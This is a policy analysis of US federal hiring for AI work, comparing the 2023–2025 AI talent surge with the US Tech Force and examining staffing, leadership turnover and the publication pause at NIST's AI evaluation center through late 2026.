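President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, on October 30, 2023. Its hiring provisions are mostly tasks with deadlines (Federal Register, 2023). OPM had 60 days to review whether agencies needed direct-hire authority for AI jobs and to consider allowing more excepted-service appointments. It had 90 days to organize pooled hiring, in which several agencies recruit from one announcement and subject experts help assess the applicants, and 120 days to issue guidance on pay.

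Vetting was a slow part of the process, but the order's provision for speeding it up was weak. It only required OPM to work with the Performance Accountability Council to "assess mechanisms" for doing so, and it set no deadline for faster vetting.

The White House deputy chief of staff for policy convened an AI and Technology Talent Task Force to speed up and track the hiring, so the same body promoted the surge and reported on its success. Its members came from OPM, GSA's technology arm, the president's personnel office and councils of agency officials.

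OPM granted the main new hiring powers in December 2023. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), by the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, lists six occupations in which direct hire covered AI jobs: information technology specialist, computer scientist, computer engineer, data scientist, operations researcher, and management and program analyst. A biologist who tests whether a model can help design a toxin would not qualify under this list, although NIST could hire one under its own direct-hire authority.

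OPM also let agencies appoint temporary excepted-service staff for up to four years to carry out the order. Agencies could adjust the qualifications for those jobs, so they could have hired a skilled hacker without a degree. OPM explained the pay incentives that agencies already had and asked Congress to raise the limits on special salary rates, critical position pay and student loan repayment.

GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) is the main independent audit. GAO selected 13 of the order's requirements that were due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. But some only required an agency to review or consider something, which it could do without hiring anyone. GAO did not measure how fast agencies hired, whom they hired or how long those people stayed.

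### Applications and hires

The order attracted many applicants. Two GSA fellowship programs, the Presidential Innovation Fellows (for senior technologists) and the US Digital Corps (for people early in their careers), received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related jobs within two weeks. The US Digital Service, a White House technology unit, drew 3,109 new applicants, of whom 507 had AI-related expertise. It expected to hire eight of those 507, or about one in 63, by the end of August 2024.

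The growth in applications to agencies is less clear. The task force wrote that applications doubled in early 2024 compared with similar periods in the two previous years, but its table shows a change of about 200%, which would mean they tripled.

The official hiring counts come from the task force, a White House update relayed by CDO Magazine (2024) and an OPM fact sheet (2024).

| Date of count | Hires since October 30, 2023 | Description of the hires |
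|---|---|---|
| End of March 2024 | More than 172 | People in "AI and AI-enabling" roles |
| End of July 2024 | More than 200 | AI experts |
| November 2024 | More than 250 | "AI practitioners" |

Agencies made more than 150 of the first 172 hires themselves, and the special programs made the rest. Those programs planned another 72 hires by the end of August, which would have raised the total to at least 244. Agencies' own hiring averaged 30 people a month through March. It must have almost stopped after that if the programs met their plan and OPM was counting the same kinds of jobs in November.

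Alternatively, as the change in wording suggests, OPM may have counted only "practitioners" in November and left out some of the supporting roles included in the earlier total. The counts therefore don't reliably show whether the surge was speeding up or slowing down.

Agencies outside the Defense Department planned to hire more than 500 additional people through September 2025 and said they needed over 350 more. The Defense Department planned over 2,500 AI-related hires by fiscal 2024 and over 9,000 by fiscal 2025, but the task force left these hires out of its totals.

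### Who counted as an AI hire

The broad "AI-enabling" category covered software engineers and data scientists, but also lawyers, sociologists, product managers and the recruiters who would find more technical staff. It could include both an engineer who tested models and a civil rights lawyer who reviewed an agency's use of AI.

The best evidence of how many surge hires were AI specialists comes from the two GSA programs, which planned 86 AI-related hires for 2024, 35 of them specialists and 51 in enabling roles. If the whole surge had the same mix, about 100 of the 250 hires were specialists. The real share could be quite different, because agencies reported their own numbers and the task force did not publish a breakdown by occupation.

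More than 15 agencies had hired at least one AI-related employee by the end of March 2024. The Department of Homeland Security had one of the largest known plans, an "AI Corps" of about 50 technologists who would work on matters such as airport security, border security and child sexual exploitation. Other surge recruits wrote policy on the government's own use of AI or helped agencies use it to speed up permits.

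This work is useful, but little of it requires someone who can test whether a new model helps people make chemical weapons. The task force wrote that recruits would help ensure that powerful models were safe, but did not say how many would do so. If the Center had filled 20 posts during the surge, about as many as its present budget supports, those employees would have made up 8% of the 250.

### Hiring speed and outside assessments

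The task force reported that agencies used direct hire in about 30% of their AI-related job announcements and relied on other routes for the rest, even after OPM had granted the new direct-hire authority. It did not report how long it took to hire people in the surge.

The first count also came too early to test the December authority well. An agency using it had at most four months to advertise, choose and hire someone by the end of March. Hiring that quickly is possible, but many of the first 172 hires had probably applied through other routes or before the authority existed.

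Job fairs provide better evidence that agencies can choose people quickly. At one in fall 2023, 32 agencies promoted about 100 technology jobs to 4,500 potential applicants and hired more than 100 people as a result. At some fairs, agencies checked qualifications and made tentative offers on the spot, though the recruits would still have needed a background check.

Outside experts disagreed about the results. Denise Zheng, chief AI officer at the contractor Accenture Federal Services, told Government Executive (2024) that the numbers were impressive, given the competition from companies and universities. Her point is fair because AI skills are scarce, but it assumes that most of the people counted had those skills.

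Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, praised the direct-hire authority but warned that the surge could become a "talent blip," according to Stanford Law School. OPM was more than a year and a half late in meeting requirements of the AI in Government Act. Ho wanted a forecast of the government's needs and an official AI occupation. His criticism has held up better than Zheng's praise. Without an official occupation, it is hard to find the surge's AI specialists in federal workforce data, let alone learn how many stayed.

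### After the order was revoked

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The direct-hire authority survived because OPM had granted it under a separate law, and the existing pay incentives also remained. The four-year excepted-service appointments were less secure because OPM had allowed them specifically for carrying out the order, but agencies could still use other parts of Schedule A.

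The administration then cut the workforce that the surge was meant to strengthen. The government shed more than 300,000 jobs in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reports that the administration also dismantled many government technology units.

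The Treasury Department was among the hardest hit. It had lost 33,000 employees by November 2026, including nearly 2,200 in information technology management, according to FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026). These figures do not separate surge hires from other staff, so they do not show how many surge hires were dismissed, how many resigned and how many stayed.

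Surge hires were probably more exposed to dismissal than most employees. If the official counts are comparable, roughly 80 of the 250 joined after March 2024 and were still in their first year when NIST and other agencies dismissed probationary staff in early 2025. People in excepted-service jobs often have weak job protection for their first two years, a period that would cover everyone hired that way during the surge. The Presidential Innovation Fellows had year-long appointments, so some would have left in any case.

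Some recruits probably did stay. The Digital Corps graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Its fellowships last two years, so these fellows most likely started during the surge, in the 2024 class of about 70. The program was designed to lead to a permanent federal job, but it is unclear how many fellows took one. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told the graduates that the government had "starved for talent."

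### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration announced the US Tech Force on December 15, 2025. OPM wanted a first group of about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent* gives the expected salaries as $150,000 to $200,000. An early-career engineer could earn more there than the $121,785 at the bottom of the Center's usual pay range in Washington.

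Tech Force launched with about 25 partner companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and xAI, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches Tech Force to recruit technologists to government*. The list later grew to about 30 and included OpenAI, Google's public-sector business and Meta, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Partners can offer training and mentors, nominate their own employees and consider hiring people who finish the program. OPM also wanted experienced managers to lead the young recruits, and LawAI expected most of those managers to come from partner companies.

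OPM finds and assesses the candidates, but each agency has to hire, vet and pay its own. LawAI warned that dividing the work this way had caused problems before. In the Presidential Management Fellows program, which the government ended in 2025, OPM chose the finalists and agencies decided whether to hire them. Over ten years, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies paid OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some candidates probably gave up during the long wait.

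The methods are similar to those of the surge. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026) notes that the Biden administration also used special programs for technologists and announcements shared by several agencies. The largest changes are in the size of the program and the role of the companies.

### Company shares during a leave of absence

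Company employees can join the Tech Force on unpaid leave and return to their companies afterward. Many technology companies pay their staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares delivered in installments over several years. Federal law forbids a company to pay someone for government work, so employees who join could lose these shares, a possibility OPM called an "existential challenge" for the program.

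The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel largely removed this obstacle in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026). It concluded that recruits can generally keep receiving shares that a company awarded earlier for private work under its standard policy, if the company does not intend them as pay for government service. The office considered a large publicly traded company where vesting depends only on continued employment, and did not consider the different arrangements common at start-ups.

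An engineer with $240,000 of shares that vest in equal quarterly installments over three years would receive $80,000 of them during a one-year leave, on top of her federal salary. For some recruits, that would make up much of the difference in pay. OPM's Kevin Hennecken, who leads the program's hiring, told MeriTalk that the opinion would help other agencies design fixed-term jobs for people from industry.

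The opinion would help the Center much less than it would help an agency modernizing its payroll system. The lawyers assumed that recruits would stay out of every matter affecting their company, work on separate technology projects and not make policy. An evaluator on leave from Microsoft could not test Microsoft's models, and selling her shares would not solve this, because she would still be a Microsoft employee. The Center should therefore prefer recruits who resign from their companies.

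### Results through November 2026

OPM began offering Tech Force candidates to agencies around April 2026. By May, agencies had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). About 60 had started by June and about 500 by November 17. LawAI had noted a target of 1,000 by September.

Recruitment improved after June. At the average pace from June to November, almost 90 people a month, the program would reach 1,000 around May 2027. OPM says it will meet its goal, and Kupor has described the program as "going really well."

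Officials gave two reasons for the slow start. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, blamed the long process between selection and the first day of work. Pete Waterman, who directs a GSA program that approves cloud services, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and was temporarily put on leave afterward.

The choice of hiring authority may have contributed to the second problem. OPM told agencies to hire Tech Force members under Schedule A, where veterans' preference can still apply. Direct hire removes the preference, but OPM says agencies cannot use it for excepted-service jobs, which include those under Schedule A. Agencies could have used direct hire with ordinary term appointments for many of the same occupations.

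Agencies are nevertheless expanding the program. NASA has its own version, and in June *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) reported a third version. Treasury has relied heavily on the Tech Force to rebuild its staff, but even all 500 members across the government would replace less than a quarter of the technology managers and specialists Treasury has lost.

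The table compares the two programs.

| | AI talent surge | US Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2023 to January 2025 | Since December 2025 |
| Target | More than 500 further hires through fiscal 2025, outside Defense | About 1,000 in the first group |
| Reported result | More than 250 in a year | About 500 at work after 11 months |
| Recruits | Technical, legal, policy and management staff | Mostly early-career technologists |
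| Legal routes | Direct hire, excepted service, fellowships and ordinary hiring | Schedule A |
| Length of service | From one year to permanent | One or two years |
| Pay | Existing scales and incentives | Expected to be $150,000 to $200,000 |
| Conflicts of interest | Ordinary federal rules | The same rules, with an opinion allowing many recruits on leave to keep vesting shares |
| Route to a permanent job | Built into the Digital Corps | None built in |
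| Number who evaluate advanced models | Not reported | Not reported |

### What the two programs show about hiring evaluators

The Tech Force's count from May, with 200 people hired but only 10 at work, is the most useful evidence on hiring speed. The delay was mainly in getting recruits started. The surge data cannot show how many days direct hire saved. Even comparing direct hires with other surge hires could mislead, because agencies tend to use direct hire for the jobs that are hardest to fill.

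It is also too early to judge how well the Tech Force keeps people, since its first members will not finish their two-year terms until 2028. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in November that a House bill would give them a faster route into permanent jobs. LawAI proposes that the president give them up to three years after they finish to apply without competing against the public. That would suit someone who wanted to spend a year at an AI company and then return to the government.

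The evidence on evaluation skill is the weakest. Thousands of people applied to both programs, but the application and hiring totals do not show how many could design a sound test of a dangerous ability. The task force also found that skilled recruits may lack the means to do the work. In its survey of 161 employees at 36 agencies, about half said they did not have the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. The sample was small and may not represent the whole government.

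LawAI argues that model evaluation would fit well within the Tech Force and could attract strong candidates, although OPM's list of typical projects does not include it. The Center could have a few members build test environments, run evaluations and write log-reading tools, while experienced staff decide what to test and interpret the results. But it would have to pay the members from its own budget. With benefits at 35% of salary, two members would cost between $405,000 and $540,000 a year, and they would leave soon after learning the work.

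## Keeping staff and leaders at the evaluation center

The Tech Force is too new to show whether federal AI recruits stay. The Center has a longer record. In 2026, two of its directors left in about three months, the White House stopped most public reporting on the models it tests, and by the end of September none of its teams was hiring.

### Staffing from 2024 to 2026

The Commerce Department quickly assembled the Center's first leadership team. It named Elizabeth Kelly director and Elham Tabassi chief technology officer in February 2024. That spring it added Paul Christiano as head of AI safety and four others, including a chief vision officer and a head of international engagement.

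Kelly left in early February 2025, a year after her appointment, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Later that month, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 NIST employees who were still on probation. The Center was more exposed than most of NIST because it was only about a year old, and most of the people it had recruited from outside government were probably still on probation. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, told Fortune (2025) that the savings "would be trivial" compared with the harm to national security.

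NIST dismissed 73 people in March, about 15% of the reported number. It does not appear to have disclosed how many worked at the Center. Even if none did, candidates had seen how easily the government could dismiss newcomers as a group.

Recruiting picked up again on December 19, 2025, when NIST asked interested people to fill out a short online form. It wanted software engineers, AI researchers, experts in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and computational and structural biologists. They could join as federal employees or guest researchers, or through nonprofits. NIST created the careers page on February 3, 2026, and advertised at least five jobs at the Center between December and May. It does not appear to have published how many it filled.

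NIST updated the careers page on September 30, and it now lists all six teams as not hiring. But the Applied Systems team still takes part in a research associateship program run through the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August.

NIST gave no reason for the halt, and its starting date is unclear. The careers page now uses the Center's new name and "SI" instead of "AI," so the September update may have been mainly a change of wording, made after hiring had stopped. The Center may have filled every post that $10 million can support, which would be good news. Or it may have stopped hiring because the fiscal year was ending, or because it had no permanent director to argue for new posts.

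### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, the Commerce Department's choice for director in April 2026, lasted four days. He had worked at Anthropic since December 2024 and at OpenAI before that. According to a Washington Post report relayed by MeriTalk, officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also wrote that the White House stepped in, and attributed the move partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions.

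According to the Commerce Department's account in The Daily Signal, Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The two accounts disagree about who made the decision and whether Burns had started the job. But the department gave no reason, so its statement does not contradict the reports about Anthropic. Parts of the government evidently still wanted to work with the company. The Daily Signal also noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that had strong hacking abilities and was available to only about 40 organizations.

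Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but in its April statement, quoted in The Daily Signal, the department called Fall the "next Director" and did not mention a time limit.

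The department did not explain the circumstances to Johnson either, according to *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Ro Khanna's August letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place and an ouster in another. The public evidence for an ouster is much weaker than in Burns's case.

NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the Center's acting head three weeks into his own job. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the Center still had none 16 weeks later, when ABC News published an Associated Press (AP) account of its troubles.

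The director vacancy makes recruiting harder. Senior candidates usually want to know what they will work on and who will defend their findings if a company or an official objects. Raman can answer those questions for now, but the next director may have other plans.

### Past employers and legal conflicts

None of these accounts mentions a legal conflict of interest. The ethics rules would not have barred Burns from running the Center. They would normally have kept him away from Anthropic's models for a year after he left the company, but a deputy could have handled that work in the meantime. He might also have had to sell shares.

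That arrangement would have been awkward, because Mythos was central to the government's worries about AI and hacking that spring. An administration could reasonably want a director who was free to deal with every major developer. But the same argument would exclude anyone who had just left OpenAI or Google, and officials could have raised it before they chose Burns.

Candidates can usually fix a legal conflict by selling shares, waiting or stepping aside from certain tests, but they cannot change where they used to work or predict which developer will be out of favor in two years.

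Christiano's case shows how the legal approach works. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed him to its board while he serves as a senior technical adviser at the Center. The foundation controls OpenAI's business and owns a large stake in it, and the conflict-of-interest law treats an organization's financial interests as those of its board members. Christiano will therefore stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

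The Center kept someone with a current role at one developer but lost someone whose job at another had ended. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because an adviser can step aside much more easily than a director. Christiano's recusal is also a substantial loss to the Center, because he has worked on evaluating advanced models there since its early days and now can't take part in evaluating any of them.

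The White House does not appear to have objected to ordinary evaluators because of their past employers, and it may never do so. Former Anthropic staff still have reason to ask whether it might object to them before they leave another job for the Center. Few organizations train people to test the most advanced models, so the Center would lose a lot if applicants from one of them stayed away.

### The halt on publishing

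In June 2026, officials told the Center to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Wall Street Journal report that revealed the instruction. The Center was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. The officials were increasingly concerned that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

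Trump had signed the order on June 2. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to the Journal's sources, some officials believed that the order assigned a new group work that the Center was already doing.

The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) shows that the halt also worried Republicans. Ted Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the Center publish "to the extent possible." He argued that open findings help other researchers, and said the Center's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

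The halt was partial, since NIST posted the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute in July. According to that assessment, the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna made a narrower complaint, writing that the Center's latest reviews of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, which the Center was directed to study under the administration's own AI Action Plan.

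There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers choose a tool. But a general pause also covers results that would be safe to release, such as a better way to calculate error margins.

The pause probably hurts recruitment from universities and nonprofits most. A postdoctoral researcher might find the Center's salary attractive, but after two years of unpublished tests she would have little to show a hiring committee. Military and intelligence specialists are more used to working without public credit. Over time, the Center could find it easier to hire hackers than scientists who study measurement. It may also lose some hackers to the NSA, because the new classified process could make the agency a more interesting place to test models.

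A written publication rule would help because candidates would know the terms for publishing their work before they accepted the job. For example, NIST could promise to release every unclassified methods paper within 60 days unless a named official objects in writing.

### Reporting to the White House

The Center still formally reports to NIST's director, but the White House has been involved since about April. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross to co-manage the Center around that time. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the later plan to move three senior officials.

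The AP's November account also says that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. By then Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. An evaluator with an unwelcome result could reasonably wonder which of five senior officials would make the final decision.

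Critics fear that officials will alter or soften the Center's findings to please the technology industry. The AP reports no case of this, but trust in the Center's neutrality could suffer even if every result is accurate. If the Center rated an Anthropic model poorly and a competitor's model well, Anthropic's staff would remember how the administration treated Burns, and a careful evaluator might not want her name on the report.

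Others argue that moving closer to the president could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer's account of the decision to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models supports the point about prominence. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. Yet the decision resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president, and the tests had little effect on it. Many evaluators would accept less independence if officials used their work.

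The evidence through November supports the critics. The Mythos and Fable decision came while Fall was director, so the Center lacked influence even after the White House began co-managing it. Cairncross, one of the two co-managers, was also among the officials who told the Center to stop publishing. The promised money had not arrived, though that depends partly on Congress. The arrangement could still work better under a permanent director whom the White House trusts.

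The House bill would authorize $20 million a year and write the Center's duties into law, and Transformer suggests that the added stability might attract more talent. But the bill also calls for a study of moving the Center out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, War and State as possible homes, so candidates might still not know which department they would be working for in three years.

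### What a departure costs

An evaluator who applied in early February 2026 and started 87 days later, the latest federal average, would have arrived in early May, soon after Burns's removal. The publishing halt came about a month later, her new director left in July, and by October the White House was planning to take three of her senior colleagues. Even if she had interesting tests to run throughout, a job offer from a developer would have become more attractive each month.

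Suppose she is also the cyber team's only specialist with SCI access, and she resigns. Agencies take an average of 55 days to get from a manager's request to an accepted offer. In the earlier timeline for a recruit who had never held a clearance, SCI access came 184 days after the accepted offer. The team would have nobody to read the intelligence for 239 days, or about eight months.

If every specialist in that post stayed for two years, the post would lack someone with SCI access about 28% of the time, compared with 15% if they stayed for four years.

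When a cleared evaluator leaves, the lost time matters more than the money spent on her background investigation. The Center also loses her knowledge of which tests break and why, and her working relationships with developers and intelligence staff. The government as a whole loses less if she moves to another agency, since she can usually take her clearance with her. If she goes to a developer, the company may test its own models better, but the Center has to start again with someone new.

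Nobody outside the government can say how often this has happened. The AP reports departures from the Center but gives no number. In a unit with about 20 federal posts, three resignations in a year would be 15% of the staff, and they could easily include everyone who understood a certain kind of test.

### Judging a team from outside

An outsider can learn a fair amount from five signs, although NIST publishes only some of the information.

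| Sign | Where to look | The Center in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Careers page and USAJOBS | None on any team |
| Filled posts | NIST's annual budget request and answers to Congress | Not published; the budget supports roughly 18 to 23 |
| Cleared share | Conditions in job notices and answers to Congress | Not published; two of five notices required a current TS/SCI |
| Length of service | Staff members' public profiles and names on successive reports | Two directors gone within months; Christiano there since 2024 |
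| Published work | NIST's website and developers' own safety reports | Mostly paused since June |

Vacancies are the easiest sign to check, but also the easiest to misread, because a team with no openings may be full or under a hiring freeze, and a team with many may be growing or losing people. The number of filled posts distinguishes these cases. If NIST reported that 19 of 20 funded posts were filled, the September halt would look harmless, but it would be alarming if only 12 were filled.

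The share of staff with clearances matters less than whether the cyber and chemical-biological teams each have at least two people who can read the intelligence, and a higher share is not always better. NIST has good reason not to publish the numbers for such small teams, since a foreign intelligence service could use them to pick targets. It could give them to congressional committees in private.

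Following one group of recruits is more useful than calculating average length of service, which is misleading because the Center was founded in late 2023 and nobody can have stayed for long. If the Center hired eight people in early 2026 and six are still there in early 2028, it has kept 75% of them through a difficult period.

While the Center's reports are paused, developers' documents are a useful check on published work. Transformer reported that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the Center. The Center may have passed its findings to security officials in confidence, so this does not prove that its tests were worse. But a researcher choosing between the two institutes can see that the British one gets public credit in these documents and the Center does not.

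Candidates should ask in an interview how many of the people hired in early 2026 are still at the Center and who has to approve its reports before release.
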